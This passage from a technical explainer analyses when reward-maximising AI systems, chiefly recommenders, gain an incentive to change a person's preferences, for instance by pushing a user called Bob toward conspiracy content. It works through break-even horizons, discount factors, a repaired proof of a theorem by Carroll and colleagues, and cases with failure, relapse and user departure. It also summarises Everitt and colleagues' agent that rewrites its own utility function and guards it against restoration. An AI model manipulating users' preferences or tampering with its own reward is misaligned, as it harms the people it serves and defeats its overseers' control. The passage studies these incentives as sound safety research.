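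This kind of switch also occurs in problems that don't involve preferences. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork between a quick reward and a larger, delayed one, where the best branch changes at γ = 0.5. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite MDP has a "Blackwell discount factor", and that any policy that is optimal at a discount factor above it is also optimal at all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. In Bob's case this threshold is 0.55, so raising γ above that never makes it optimal to leave him alone again.

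### Turning a discount factor into a number of steps

The case for converting γ into a horizon and using only the first formula rests on a sound equivalence. If an undiscounted interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, the chance that it reaches a step *t* steps from now is $\gamma^t$, so its expected total equals the discounted total. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) states this equivalence as a lemma and traces it to work by Derman in 1970.

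Such an interaction lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes the effective horizon, beyond which steps contribute negligibly, as being of this order.

When the change takes one step, the conversion is exact. At the threshold, γ is $(r_0-c)/(r_1-c)$, so 1 − γ is $(r_1-r_0)/(r_1-c)$, and therefore

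$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=\frac{r_1-c}{r_1-r_0}$$

This is the break-even horizon for *k* = 1, and for Bob both are 2.22. The totals also match away from the threshold. With *n* = 1/(1 − γ), leaving the person alone earns $nr_0$ and a one-step change earns $c+(n-1)r_1$, the same totals as over *n* undiscounted steps. For example, at γ = 0.9, Bob's discounted totals are 100 and 800, the same as over ten undiscounted steps.

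For slower changes, the two numbers separate. With Bob's payoffs, the thresholds are:

| Steps the change takes | Break-even horizon | Break-even γ | 1/(1 − γ) at that γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.22 | 0.550 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 4.44 | 0.742 | 3.87 |
| 5 | 11.11 | 0.887 | 8.87 |
| 20 | 44.44 | 0.971 | 33.96 |
| 100 | 222.22 | 0.994 | 167.77 |

Treating γ as the probability that an interaction continues after each step explains the gap. With γ = 0.91, the average interaction lasts 11.11 steps. If every interaction lasted exactly that long, a five-step change would leave 6.11 steps to benefit from the result. With random endings, the system spends an average of 4.18 steps on the change and 6.93 steps after it, because some interactions end before the change is complete and others run far beyond the average.

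Whatever the payoffs, discounting at γ = 1 − 1/*n* puts a larger share of the weight on the time after a *k*-step change than *n* equally weighted steps do. The share is $(1-1/n)^k$ under discounting and $1-k/n$ with equal weights, and by Bernoulli's inequality the first is greater whenever *k* is at least 2 and *n* is greater than 1. A designer who converts γ to 1/(1 − γ) equally weighted steps can therefore miss an incentive to change someone. At γ = 0.9, the conversion gives ten steps, over which a five-step change to Bob earns 0, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. With discounting at 0.9, the change earns about 181, compared with 100.

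Other definitions of the effective horizon give different numbers. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it as the smallest number of steps after which at most a chosen share η of the total discount weight remains. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps, but this definition gives 299 for η = 5%. Setting η to $(r_0-c)/(r_1-c)$ makes this definition an exact test for slow changes. Influence then increases the AI's return exactly when *k* is smaller than the effective horizon. For Bob at γ = 0.9, that horizon is six steps, so a five-step change increases the return and a six-step change does not.

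Some systems are trained without discounting, so they need no conversion. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training large language models set γ to 1, so the horizon is the length of the episode. But many of these setups reward the language model only at the end of the episode, so a mathematical model with a steady payoff at every step describes them poorly.

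### A small gain in the kitchen

Bob's payoff rises tenfold, but the gain is much smaller in the cooking game *Overcooked*. If the human player does the job they prefer and the robot does the other, a dish gives 25 + 1 = 26 points to a player who cares only about plates and 25 + 3 = 28 to one who cares only about onions. Turning a plate lover into an onion lover therefore gains 2 points per dish.

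Suppose that blocking the plates to bring this about uses up the time needed to make one dish. If we count in dishes instead of steps, $r_0$ is 26, *c* is 0, $r_1$ is 28 and *k* is 1, so the break-even horizon is 28/2 = 14. With time for 14 dishes, the robot can leave the player alone and earn 14 × 26 = 364, or lose one dish and earn 13 × 28 = 364. With time for 15, it earns 390 by leaving the player alone and 392 by blocking. Blocking therefore earns more only if the game has time for more than 14 dishes, counting the lost one. If the game never ends and rewards are discounted, the discount factor per dish must exceed 26/28, or about 0.929. If a dish takes 20 steps, that is about 0.996 per step.

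This calculation treats the change in taste as sudden, but each onion closes only half of the remaining gap. A former plate lover therefore gets 0 extra points from the first onion, 0.5 from the second and 0.75 from the third, while a full onion lover gets 1 from each. The shortfalls of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on never add up to more than 2 points, the gain from one dish, so the break-even point moves from 14 dishes to about 15.

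The number of points the robot loses by blocking matters more. Carroll and colleagues assume that how quickly a dish is finished does not affect the reward, so in their version the robot loses nothing by blocking the plates. The first dish the player makes by delivering onions then gives 25 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 26.25 points, which is already more than 26. The robot therefore has a reason to interfere from the first dish, whereas if delays reduce the reward, it has a reason to interfere with the same player only in games of about 15 dishes or more.

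The answer is also sensitive to measurement error because the gain is so small. If the onion lover's dish were worth 27 instead of 28, and the change were sudden and meant forgoing one dish, the break-even horizon would be 27 dishes. If the dish were worth 26, the incentive would disappear. Bob's result would easily hold despite errors of this relative size.

### When the change is free and immediate

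If reward does not fall during the change, *c* equals $r_0$ and the fraction $(r_0-c)/(r_1-c)$ is zero. With discounting and an infinite horizon, any γ above 0 is then enough, even if the change takes many steps. If the change is immediate, *k* is 0, so all the weight falls after the change and influence yields more reward whatever the discount factor.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study an agent that can make changes this easily, but to itself. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and its next utility function, which gives every possible history a score between 0 and 1. They call an agent hedonistic if it judges each step by the utility function it will have after that step.

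They prove that, for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a hedonistic agent does as well as possible by rewriting its utility function to one that always returns 1. No utility function can give more than 1 at any step, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). An agent that always chooses the constant function scores 1 at every step, including the step when it first makes the change, because the new function applies to that step too. It therefore reaches the maximum whatever it does in the world.

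In one example, an agent's task is to play chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility function to 1. After that, it no longer needs to win and only has to make sure nobody restores the old function.

The theorem shows that rewriting the utility function is optimal, but not that every optimal policy does it. If the original function would return 1 at every step, leaving it alone is also optimal. If the agent can't guarantee this, every policy that keeps the original function scores below the maximum, so every optimal policy changes it. Putting all the utility functions on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't remove the incentive in general. It did so for Bob only because the system could give his natural self a perfect score at every step by doing nothing.

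The result depends on which utility function the agent uses to evaluate the future. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proved that an agent will not rewrite its utility function if it evaluates changes by its present one and, among other assumptions, changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop the strict-improvement requirement. They show that if an agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its later actions, all its optimal policies remain optimal under its original utility function. The chess player would foresee that a future self satisfied with any position would win fewer games, so it would leave its utility function unchanged.

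Under the momentary-preference reward, a system treats the person's preferences much as the hedonistic agent treats its own utility function. But changing a person usually takes time and sacrifices some reward. The reward for the step on which the change begins is calculated from the person's old preferences, so the total is lower if the person objects to the change. Changing someone's tastes or beliefs may also take weeks, during which the system misses out on other reward.

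The system is also limited to preferences that people can actually come to have, whereas a hedonistic agent can give itself a utility function that every outcome satisfies. Influenced Bob, for example, scores a step at −100 if the conspiracy content stops. The system still has to satisfy the new preferences, so $r_1$ is at most the highest reward it can achieve under them.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model overstates what an agent can do, because it allows any self-modification at any time. This assumption strengthens their result about agents that use their present utility function, since those agents refrain even when every change is available. But it makes the theorem about hedonistic agents less applicable in practice, because a less capable agent might be unable to make the change, or might have to give something up to make it.

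Suppose a person scores each day at 0.8 if an assistant leaves them alone. The assistant can instead spend 30 days changing them into someone who scores each day at 0.9, but they score each day at 0.5 during the change. Compared with leaving them alone, the change loses 9 points and then gains 0.1 a day, so it is worthwhile only if the assistant optimizes over more than 120 days, or with a daily discount factor above about 0.990. A hedonistic agent able to rewrite itself faces no such delay. But if more effective persuasion cut the change from 30 days to three, the assistant would break even after 12 days instead of 120.

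## Why a lasting gain always wins over a long enough horizon

The break-even formulas assume one constant reward before a change, another during it and a third afterwards. In most models, the reward also depends on the external state and on what the system does there. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in many such models, changing a person is optimal over every sufficiently long horizon if it raises the highest reward per step that the system can sustain indefinitely. This holds however much reward the system loses while making the change.

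### What the theorem says

The paper's Theorem 1 concerns a model with two preference states, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$, in which the person starts in $\theta_{\text{old}}$. There are finitely many external states and actions, and every action has a single, certain result. The person moves to $\theta_{\text{new}}$ only if the system takes an "influence action" in a particular external state, which it can reach. They never move back.

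The theorem compares average rewards. The average reward of a policy π that starts from external state *s* and preference state θ is

$$\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Let $\bar r_0$ be the highest average the system can earn from the start without ever taking the influence action. Let $\bar r_1$ be the highest average it can earn starting just after that action.

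**Theorem.** If $\bar r_1>\bar r_0$, there is a horizon beyond which every policy that is optimal under the momentary-preference reward influences the person.

Carroll and colleagues require the gap between the averages to exceed some ε, which must be positive for the proof to work but can be arbitrarily small. They also take for granted that doing nothing leaves the person in $\theta_{\text{old}}$. If inaction caused the change, the best policy might match the inaction baseline, and then the change would not count as influence.

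The theorem does not apply to the original Bob, because he goes back to his natural preferences when the conspiracy content stops. If one exposure changed him permanently, $\bar r_0$ would be 10 and $\bar r_1$ would be 100, so the theorem would apply to this "permanent Bob".

### The proof

The proof first constructs a policy that changes the person's preferences. This policy takes the shortest route to the external state where the influence action works, performs that action as its *k*-th step, and from then on chooses actions that earn $\bar r_1$.

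That last part can be a stationary policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. With finitely many states and no randomness, such a policy eventually returns to a state it has already visited and then repeats the same loop forever. Its average reward is the mean reward around the loop, so the limit in the definition exists.

Next, Carroll and colleagues show that the first *k* steps have no effect on the average (their Lemma 1). Let $G_k$ be the total reward from those steps and $G'_{h-k}$ the total from the remaining *h* − *k*. Then

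$$\frac{G_k+G'_{h-k}}{h}=\frac{G_k}{h}+\frac{h-k}{h}\cdot\frac{G'_{h-k}}{h-k}$$

As *h* grows, $G_k$ stays fixed, so the first term goes to 0, while the factor (*h* − *k*)/*h* goes to 1. The average reward of the whole policy, counted from the start, therefore approaches $\bar r_1$, the average after the change. For example, Permanent Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and every later one at 100, so his average is 80 over ten steps, 98 over a hundred and 99.8 over a thousand.

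The last part turns a gap in averages into a gap in totals. Take any policy $\pi_i$ that never takes the influence action. Its average is at most $\bar r_0$, so the difference between the two policies' averages over *h* steps tends to a limit above ε. Some horizon $H_i$ therefore exists such that, for every *h* > $H_i$,

$$\frac{U_h(\text{influence})-U_h(\pi_i)}{h}>\varepsilon$$

where $U_h$ is the total over *h* steps. Multiplying by *h* puts the influencing policy more than ε*h* ahead. Carroll and colleagues then take the largest $H_i$ over all the policies that never influence the person. Beyond that horizon, none of those policies can be optimal.

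### Policies that depend on the time left

A finite set of thresholds always has a largest member, but an infinite set may not. Carroll and colleagues expect finitely many policies because the model is finite. This holds for deterministic stationary policies, since there are only finitely many ways to assign one action to each state. But over a finite horizon, the best policy may depend on how many steps remain, as they point out elsewhere in the paper. There are infinitely many such policies across all horizons, so the proof has a gap.

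Suppose an assistant manages a person's savings. Each day it can spend the interest, which the person scores at 1, or spend everything on a party, which they score at 5. After a party no money is left, and the person scores every later day at 0. While the savings last, the assistant can also push the person into taking up a free hobby. They score the day of the push at −6 and every day after it at 2.

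Over five days or more, the only sensible stationary policy that doesn't influence the person's preferences is to spend the interest every day. A policy that depends on the date can do better by spending the interest until the last day and then throwing the party.

| Days | Interest every day | Interest, then a party on the last day | Hobby from the first day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
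| 10 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| 13 | 13 | 17 | 18 |

Someone who compared only stationary policies would conclude that the incentive begins at nine days. It actually begins at 13.

The theorem still holds, because knowing the date adds only 4 points here, however long the horizon. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) describes a related pattern in discounted problems where each state has a single best action. Over a long horizon, the optimal rule varies with time only during a final stretch of fixed length. To repair the proof, we need to show that the extra reward from acting differently near the end of the horizon always stays below some fixed limit.

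### Repairing the proof by cutting out loops

The tool comes from Zwick and Paterson (1996), *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*. They study games in which two players extend a path through a graph, one trying to raise the average reward along it and the other trying to lower it. They note that the best moves in a game of fixed length may not follow a stationary rule. Their method is to follow the path and cut out a loop each time it returns to a state already on it. The remaining path has no repeated states, so it is short.

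Let *n* be the number of external states, *M* the highest single-step reward under the original preferences, and *m* the lowest single-step reward under either set of preferences.

*If the system leaves the person alone.* Consider any path of H steps on which the person keeps their original preferences throughout. Every loop we cut out has a mean reward of at most $\bar r_0$, because the system could have gone round that loop forever. At most *n* − 1 steps remain, each worth at most *M*. The final action needs separate treatment, because it may be the influence action, which at that point comes too late to affect any scored preferences. That step is worth at most *M* as well. So at most *n* steps can beat the average, and

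$$U_H\le H\bar r_0+n(M-\bar r_0)$$

*If the system changes the person.* It can reach the right external state and take the influence action within *n* steps. It then walks to the best loop available under the new preferences and goes round it until time runs out. The walk and the unfinished last lap take at most *n* − 1 steps between them. So at most 2*n* − 1 steps fall outside complete laps, each worth at least *m*, and

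$$U_H\ge H\bar r_1-(2n-1)(\bar r_1-m)$$

Comparing the two bounds, influence earns more whenever

$$H>\frac{n(M-\bar r_0)+(2n-1)(\bar r_1-m)}{\bar r_1-\bar r_0}$$

This completes the proof without taking a maximum over policies. The first bound holds for every path that leaves the person's preferences alone, so it makes no difference whether the policy behind the path is stationary or depends on the time. A policy that picks actions at random earns a weighted average over paths, so the bound covers it too. ∎

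A simpler but weaker version uses only *D*, the difference between the highest and lowest rewards anywhere in the model:

$$H>\frac{(3n-1)D}{\bar r_1-\bar r_0}$$

For permanent Bob, *n* is 1 and no step under his natural preferences scores above 10, so the first formula gives 200/90, or 2.22 steps, which is exactly the break-even horizon. For the assistant with the savings, the formula gives 32 days, although the incentive begins at 13 days. The formula's figure is higher because it allows for two steps at the party's score and three at the push's score, even though the party and the push can each happen only once.

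The simpler version can't be improved by much more than a factor of three without knowing more about the model. If a change takes *n* steps, each at the lowest possible reward, and every later step earns the highest possible reward, the break-even horizon is exactly $nD/(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$.

We can also give a long enough horizon without knowing the size of the gap, provided all rewards are whole numbers between −*W* and *W*. A loop visits at most *n* states, so its mean reward is a fraction with a denominator of at most *n*. Two such fractions are either equal or at least 1/*n*² apart. Since *D* is at most 2*W*, a horizon of 6*Wn*³ is enough whenever $\bar r_1$ exceeds $\bar r_0$. Zwick and Paterson use the same fact about fractions to recover exact averages from long finite games. For permanent Bob this formula gives 600 steps, although three are enough, so it is mainly useful as a guarantee.

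Zwick and Paterson explain that, with one decision-maker and no randomness, the best average is the highest mean reward of any loop the system can reach. An algorithm by Richard Karp finds this value in time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of possible moves, so a modeller does not have to search through policies. Running the algorithm without the influence action gives $\bar r_0$, and running it from the state just after that action gives $\bar r_1$.

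### Why the cost of the change does not appear

The theorem's condition does not depend on how much the person dislikes being changed. If natural Bob scored the first exposure at −1,000,000 instead of −100, his average over a billion steps would still be about 99.999, and in the limit it would be exactly 100. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* states that average reward depends only on a policy's long-run behaviour, so anything gained or lost in a finite time does not affect it.

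A larger one-off loss requires a longer horizon. The loss enters the bound through *m*, the lowest reward, and each extra point of loss adds $1/(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$ steps to the break-even point. With a first score of −1,000,000, permanent Bob's break-even horizon is about 11,112 steps, which a recommender showing one item a minute would pass in under eight days.

If the new preferences leave a person with regret that takes 20 points off every later step, $\bar r_1$ falls by 20, which can eliminate the gap. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on any lasting reduction in the person's scores, but not on distress limited to the transition, however severe. Setting the reward for the influence action to minus infinity would amount to forbidding the action.

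A person's objections give them little protection against a permanent change, because the objections reduce the AI's reward for only a fixed number of steps, while the change increases it for all the remaining steps.

### Discount factors close to 1

The same gap in averages makes influence optimal in an endless interaction if γ is close enough to 1. The bounds on totals give a short proof. As before, treat 1 − γ as the probability that an undiscounted interaction ends after each step, so that it lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Both bounds on $U_H$ are straight lines in H, and they hold at every horizon, including short ones. Averaging them over the possible lengths therefore just replaces H with 1/(1 − γ). Influence earns more whenever 1/(1 − γ) exceeds the bound on the horizon, and in particular whenever

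$$\gamma>1-\frac{\bar r_1-\bar r_0}{(3n-1)D}$$

This inequality only guarantees that an incentive exists above a certain γ. For slow changes, the incentive may begin at a lower value.

Discounting also removes the difficulty with time-dependent policies. An endless interaction has no last day, and some stationary policy is always optimal. Carroll and colleagues could therefore take the largest of finitely many thresholds, as they do in their argument, and the step would work without repair, with thresholds for γ instead of horizons. In the savings example, the assistant can no longer save the party for the end. Spending the interest is worth 1/(1 − γ), and starting the hobby is worth 2/(1 − γ) − 8. The hobby wins when 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 8, which means γ > 0.875. With a fixed horizon, the interaction had to last more than 12 days for the hobby to win.

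Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a formula that shows where the one-off cost goes. For a stationary policy with average reward $\bar r$, the discounted total is

$$\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}+b+\text{a term that vanishes as }\gamma\to1$$

where *b* is a constant that depends on the policy and the starting state. Changing permanent Bob is worth 100/(1 − γ) − 200, and leaving him alone is worth 10/(1 − γ). The cost of changing him is entirely in the −200. As γ approaches 1, the first terms grow without limit and the constant stays where it is.

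The formula also holds when actions have random results, so the discounted version of the theorem doesn't need a deterministic model. If the best average from the start is higher when the influence action is available than when it is forbidden, every optimal policy has a positive probability of using that action once γ is close enough to 1.

### Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell studied this limit in "Discrete dynamic programming" (1962). According to the abstract, reproduced by Celebratio Mathematica, he treated undiscounted problems as a limiting case of discounted ones. A policy is now called Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

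Every finite MDP has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* outlines why. The discounted total of a stationary policy solves a set of linear equations, which makes it a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' totals is also such a ratio. Unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ, and above the last of these the same policy stays ahead. Since there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and starting states, there is a last crossing point overall, and it lies below 1. For permanent Bob, the difference between changing him and leaving him alone is

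$$\frac{200\gamma-110}{1-\gamma}$$

which is zero only at his break-even discount factor, 0.55.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible average reward, so if $\bar r_1$ exceeds $\bar r_0$, every such policy influences the person. But a policy can have the highest average without being Blackwell-optimal. If a system left permanent Bob alone for a thousand steps before changing him, its average would still be 100, even though it would earn 90 fewer points at each of those steps. Its policy would not be Blackwell-optimal, because that requires changing him immediately.

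Below the last crossing point, the best policy can switch many times. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* constructs models in which the optimal policy alternates between two policies, switching at any chosen values of γ. One policy collects a reward of 1 and stops. The other collects a series of rewards whose discounted total is a polynomial in γ, and the rewards can be chosen so that the polynomial crosses 1 at those values. So a modeller who finds that influence is suboptimal at γ = 0.9 and 0.95 can't safely infer that it is suboptimal at 0.99.

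The best policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The 2023 paper gives a general upper bound on this threshold, but it is very cautious. For permanent Bob the bound is about 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the true threshold is 0.55. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves on this bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. If γ is written as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ works like an interest rate, the threshold value of ρ is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients of limited size. With two states, as for permanent Bob, the polynomial has degree at most 1 and its coefficients are no larger than 600. A positive root is then at least 1/600, so the threshold for γ is at most about 0.998.

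In larger models the threshold can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite models with random transitions in which 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold grows like $2^{n/3}$, where *n* now counts all the states of the MDP. Even when transitions are deterministic, this quantity can grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

Those figures concern the discount factor at which the whole optimal policy stops changing, including its choices between options with equal averages. A much lower discount factor is enough to secure the highest average. For deterministic games with whole-number rewards, Allamigeon and colleagues credit Zwick and Paterson with showing that 1/(1 − γ) only needs to exceed 8*Wn*³. In the deterministic models that Theorem 1 covers, the incentive to change a person can therefore become permanent at a discount factor well below the one at which the whole optimal policy stops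 changing.

### What the condition leaves open

The condition is sufficient for an influence incentive but not necessary. If the averages are equal, the theorem doesn't determine whether there is an incentive, because either outcome is possible. Suppose a permanent change alters the reward only once, which leaves the averages equal. If it adds 50 points, the change is optimal over any horizon long enough to collect them, but if it subtracts 50, the change is never optimal.

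Influence can be optimal even if the average reward is lower after the change. Suppose a person scores each step at 10 if left alone and scores the influence action at 5. After the change, they score the first step at 20 and every later step at 0. The long-run average falls from 10 to 0, so the system should not influence them early on. But if it waits until two steps remain, those steps total 25 (5 + 20) instead of 20. The optimal policy therefore includes influence for every horizon of two steps or more.

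The theorem also treats H as the length of the whole interaction. A system that instead plans H steps ahead before each action can postpone a change forever, even though every plan it makes includes one. Suppose a person scores each step at 1 if left alone, scores the influence action at 0, and afterwards alternates between scores of 0 and 4, starting with 0. Looking ten steps ahead, the system can get a total of 16 by influencing the person now, 17 by waiting one step first, and at most 15 by waiting longer. It therefore waits, and because it faces the same choice at every later step, it keeps waiting. With a planning depth of 11, it would influence the person immediately. Larger even depths also lead to endless waiting and larger odd depths to immediate influence, so a "sufficiently long" horizon does not guarantee influence if the system replans at each step.

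Finally, a gap in averages is not evidence that the change is good or bad for the person, because permanent versions of Bob and Diana would have the same averages. Carroll and colleagues imagine a model that starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's. If the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, any objective based only on the model's structure and rewards gets at least one of the two cases wrong. The researchers accept that a better model could in principle include whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information from people in practice.

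## Whether the new preferences can be reached and whether they last

Theorem 1 assumes that the influence action always works and that its effect is permanent. In practice, an attempt to change someone can fail, the change can wear off, and the person can leave. Each of these can be modeled with one extra probability, and in each case the incentive to influence the person remains over a wide range of that probability's values.

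### Reachable and absorbing preference states

Carroll and colleagues call a preference state θ reachable if at least one policy π gives it a positive probability at some step *t*:

$$P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi)>0$$

In a finite model, a simple search finds the reachable preference states. An arrow runs from one pair (s, θ) to another whenever some action has a positive probability of leading there, and the search follows these arrows from the starting pair. With N pairs in total, every reachable pair is at most N − 1 arrows from the start. A preference state more than H − 1 arrows away cannot be reached in time to be used for scoring within the horizon.

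An unreachable preference state has no effect on the momentary-preference reward, however high its rewards are, because no step uses its reward function. It can affect ParetoUD because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, it adds one more self who must rate a policy at least as highly as doing nothing.

Reachability is a weak condition, since a chance of one in a million is enough. It also leaves open whether the change lasts. A preference state is absorbing if the person never leaves it, whatever the system does:

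$$\sum_{s'}T(s',\theta\mid s,\theta,a)=1\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and }a$$

An absorbing state is not enough to create an influence incentive. Suppose one exposure permanently changed Bob into someone who scores every step at 5. Compared with leaving him alone, the system would lose 110 on the first step and 5 on every later one, so influencing him would not be optimal over any horizon.

Changing a person's preferences can also be optimal without an absorbing state. Theorem 1 doesn't cover the original Bob because his change has to be maintained, but once influenced, he rewards the content that maintains it. His break-even horizon and discount factor are therefore the same as permanent Bob's.

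Upkeep matters more when the person dislikes it. Suppose Bob's new preferences wear off, so that every *m* steps the system has to expose natural Bob again, for a reward of −100. Each cycle then earns −100 + 100(*m* − 1), compared with 10*m* for leaving him alone. Influence earns more if *m* is above 2.22, the same as the break-even horizon, because a temporary change has to make up for the initial loss before it wears off. A three-step cycle averages 33.3 per step, and a two-step cycle averages 0.

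### Attempts that fail

Suppose that each attempt to change Bob's preferences succeeds with probability *p*, and that he gives every attempt a score of *c*. A successful attempt changes his preferences permanently, and a failed one leaves them as they were.

One attempt gives up $r_0-c$. If it succeeds, every later step gains $r_1-r_0$, which is worth $\gamma(r_1-r_0)/(1-\gamma)$ at the time of the attempt. Multiplying this by *p* and comparing it with the cost shows that the attempt is worthwhile when

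$$\gamma p(r_1-r_0)>(1-\gamma)(r_0-c)$$

After a failure, the system faces the same choice as before, so the condition also determines whether it should keep trying until it succeeds. For Bob at γ = 0.9, the left side is 81*p* and the right side is 11, so *p* must exceed about 0.14. Trying until success is worth about 286 in total if *p* = 0.2 and about −53 if *p* = 0.1, compared with 100 for leaving him alone.

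Any positive *p* is enough if γ is close enough to 1. Solving the condition for γ gives

$$\gamma>\frac{r_0-c}{r_0-c+p(r_1-r_0)}$$

For Bob, the threshold is 0.55 when every attempt works and about 0.992 when one attempt in a hundred works. Randomness in how long the change takes lowers the threshold slightly, because under discounting the gain from an early success is larger than the loss from a late one. With *p* = 0.2, a change takes five attempts on average and the threshold is about 0.859, compared with 0.887 for a change that always takes exactly five steps.

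Without discounting, an attempt with *h* steps left is worthwhile if $p(h-1)(r_1-r_0)$ exceeds $r_0-c$. With *p* = 0.2, the optimal policy keeps exposing natural Bob while at least eight steps remain, then stops.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that *p* stays the same however many attempts have failed. If some people are much harder to change than others, each failure is evidence that this person is one of them, and a policy that takes this evidence into account will stop sooner.

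### Changes that wear off at random

Suppose instead that the first attempt always works, but after each step in his influenced state Bob relapses with probability δ. The system then has to change him again. On average he stays influenced for 1/δ steps, so a cycle consists of one step at *c* and 1/δ steps at $r_1$. Its average reward per step is

$$\frac{c+r_1/\delta}{1+1/\delta}=\frac{\delta c+r_1}{1+\delta}$$

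This exceeds $r_0$ when

$$\delta<\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_0-c}$$

For Bob the limit is 90/110, or about 0.82. If he relapses after half of his influenced steps, changing his preferences again each time gives an average reward of 33.3 per step. If he relapses after 90% of them (δ = 0.9), the average falls to about 5.3, and leaving him alone is better.

If the right-hand side is above 1, the incentive remains at every relapse rate. Suppose natural Bob scored exposure at −50 instead of −100. Even if he relapsed after every influenced step, his scores would alternate between −50 and 100 and average 25.

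When a person can relapse, their objections count in a way they don't when the change is permanent, because the system incurs the penalty again after every relapse. If natural Bob scored exposure at −1,000,000, δ would have to be below about 0.00009 for changing him to be optimal, so the change would have to last more than 11,000 steps on average.

Failed attempts and relapse can occur together. Relapse shrinks the expected future gain just as extra discounting would, so γ(1 − δ) takes the place of γ in adding it up, and the condition becomes

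$$\gamma p(r_1-r_0)>\big(1-\gamma(1-\delta)\big)(r_0-c)$$

Setting δ to 0 recovers the earlier condition. If every attempt works and γ is 0.9, Bob's relapse probability must be below about 0.71. As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes $p(r_1-r_0)>\delta(r_0-c)$, which depends on δ and *p* only through their ratio. In this limit, if only 14% of attempts succeed, Bob's relapse probability must be below about 0.11.

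### Driving the person away

An unwelcome attempt to change someone's preferences may also make them leave. Suppose that Bob leaves for good with probability *q* when the system first shows him conspiracy content, and that the reward is 0 at every step after he leaves. If he stays, his preferences change permanently.

Compared with leaving him alone, losing him costs $r_0$ at every later step, and changing him gains $r_1-r_0$ at every later step. In the long run, influence earns more when

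$$(1-q)(r_1-r_0)>q\,r_0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<1-\frac{r_0}{r_1}$$

For Bob, *q* must be below 0.9. At γ = 0.9, the loss from the first exposure still matters and lowers this limit to about 0.78.

The first exposure causes a loss only once, so a longer horizon spreads that loss over more steps. But if Bob leaves, the system loses 10 points at every remaining step, so the total loss grows in proportion to the horizon and the average loss per step stays close to 10. The gain also grows in proportion to the horizon, so the result depends on the ratio of $r_0$ to $r_1$.

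The limit on *q* also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. With a fixed horizon, adding 100 to all of Bob's rewards doesn't change which policy is optimal. When Bob can leave, it does matter, because $r_0$ rises to 110 and $r_1$ to 200 while the reward after he leaves stays at 0. The limit on *q* then drops from 0.9 to 0.45. A recommender that counts clicks has a natural zero, because absent users don't click. For scores that people assign to their own lives, someone has to decide what the reward after departure should be.

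The result changes again if Bob might still leave after being influenced. Suppose that permanent Bob, once influenced, leaves with probability 1% after each step. The system can then expect at most 9,900 points in total from influencing him, while not influencing him earns 10 points per step indefinitely. In an endless interaction, influence is optimal at γ = 0.9 but stops being optimal above about 0.9989. In a small example from Carroll and colleagues with the same feature, any stationary policy that has a chance of taking an irreversible exit averages 0 in the long run, while staying averages 1.

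With a fixed end date, the system still has an incentive to change Bob's preferences, because it can wait. It does best to leave him alone until 231 steps remain and then change his preferences. By that point, the expected gain from one more influenced step exceeds the 10 points that waiting would earn.

Users' ability to leave can also strengthen the incentive. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommender whose users may leave whenever they don't click. (A bandit is a problem in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.) Each user has a fixed, hidden type, which determines how likely they are to click on each category of item and how likely they are to leave if they don't. The reward is the number of clicks before the user leaves, and the recommender's choices affect how long the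 user stays.

In their example, users leave the first time they don't click, so someone who clicks with probability P clicks P/(1 − P) times on average. Type x makes up 40% of users and clicks on category 1 with probability 0.5 and category 2 with probability 0.4. Type y clicks on them with probabilities 0.28 and 0.39. Always recommending category 1 earns about 0.633 clicks per user, and always recommending category 2 earns about 0.650. The best policy starts with category 2 and switches to category 1 after several rounds, because the users who remain by then are more likely to be type x.

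No user's type changes in this model, so it contains no influence in the sense of a DR-MDP. But suppose a system could turn a user who clicks half the time into one who clicks nine times out of ten. Over a fixed number of steps, this change would multiply expected clicks by 1.8. If users leave the first time they don't click, it would raise expected clicks from 1 to 9. In that case, if clicking on one unusual item causes the change, showing the item increases expected clicks whenever the user clicks on it with a probability above 0.1, even if almost nine in ten users would leave.

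### Preferences that change gradually

In the examples so far, each person has moved between two distinct states. Other researchers model preferences that shift a little with each recommendation, and some of them start from a different objective.

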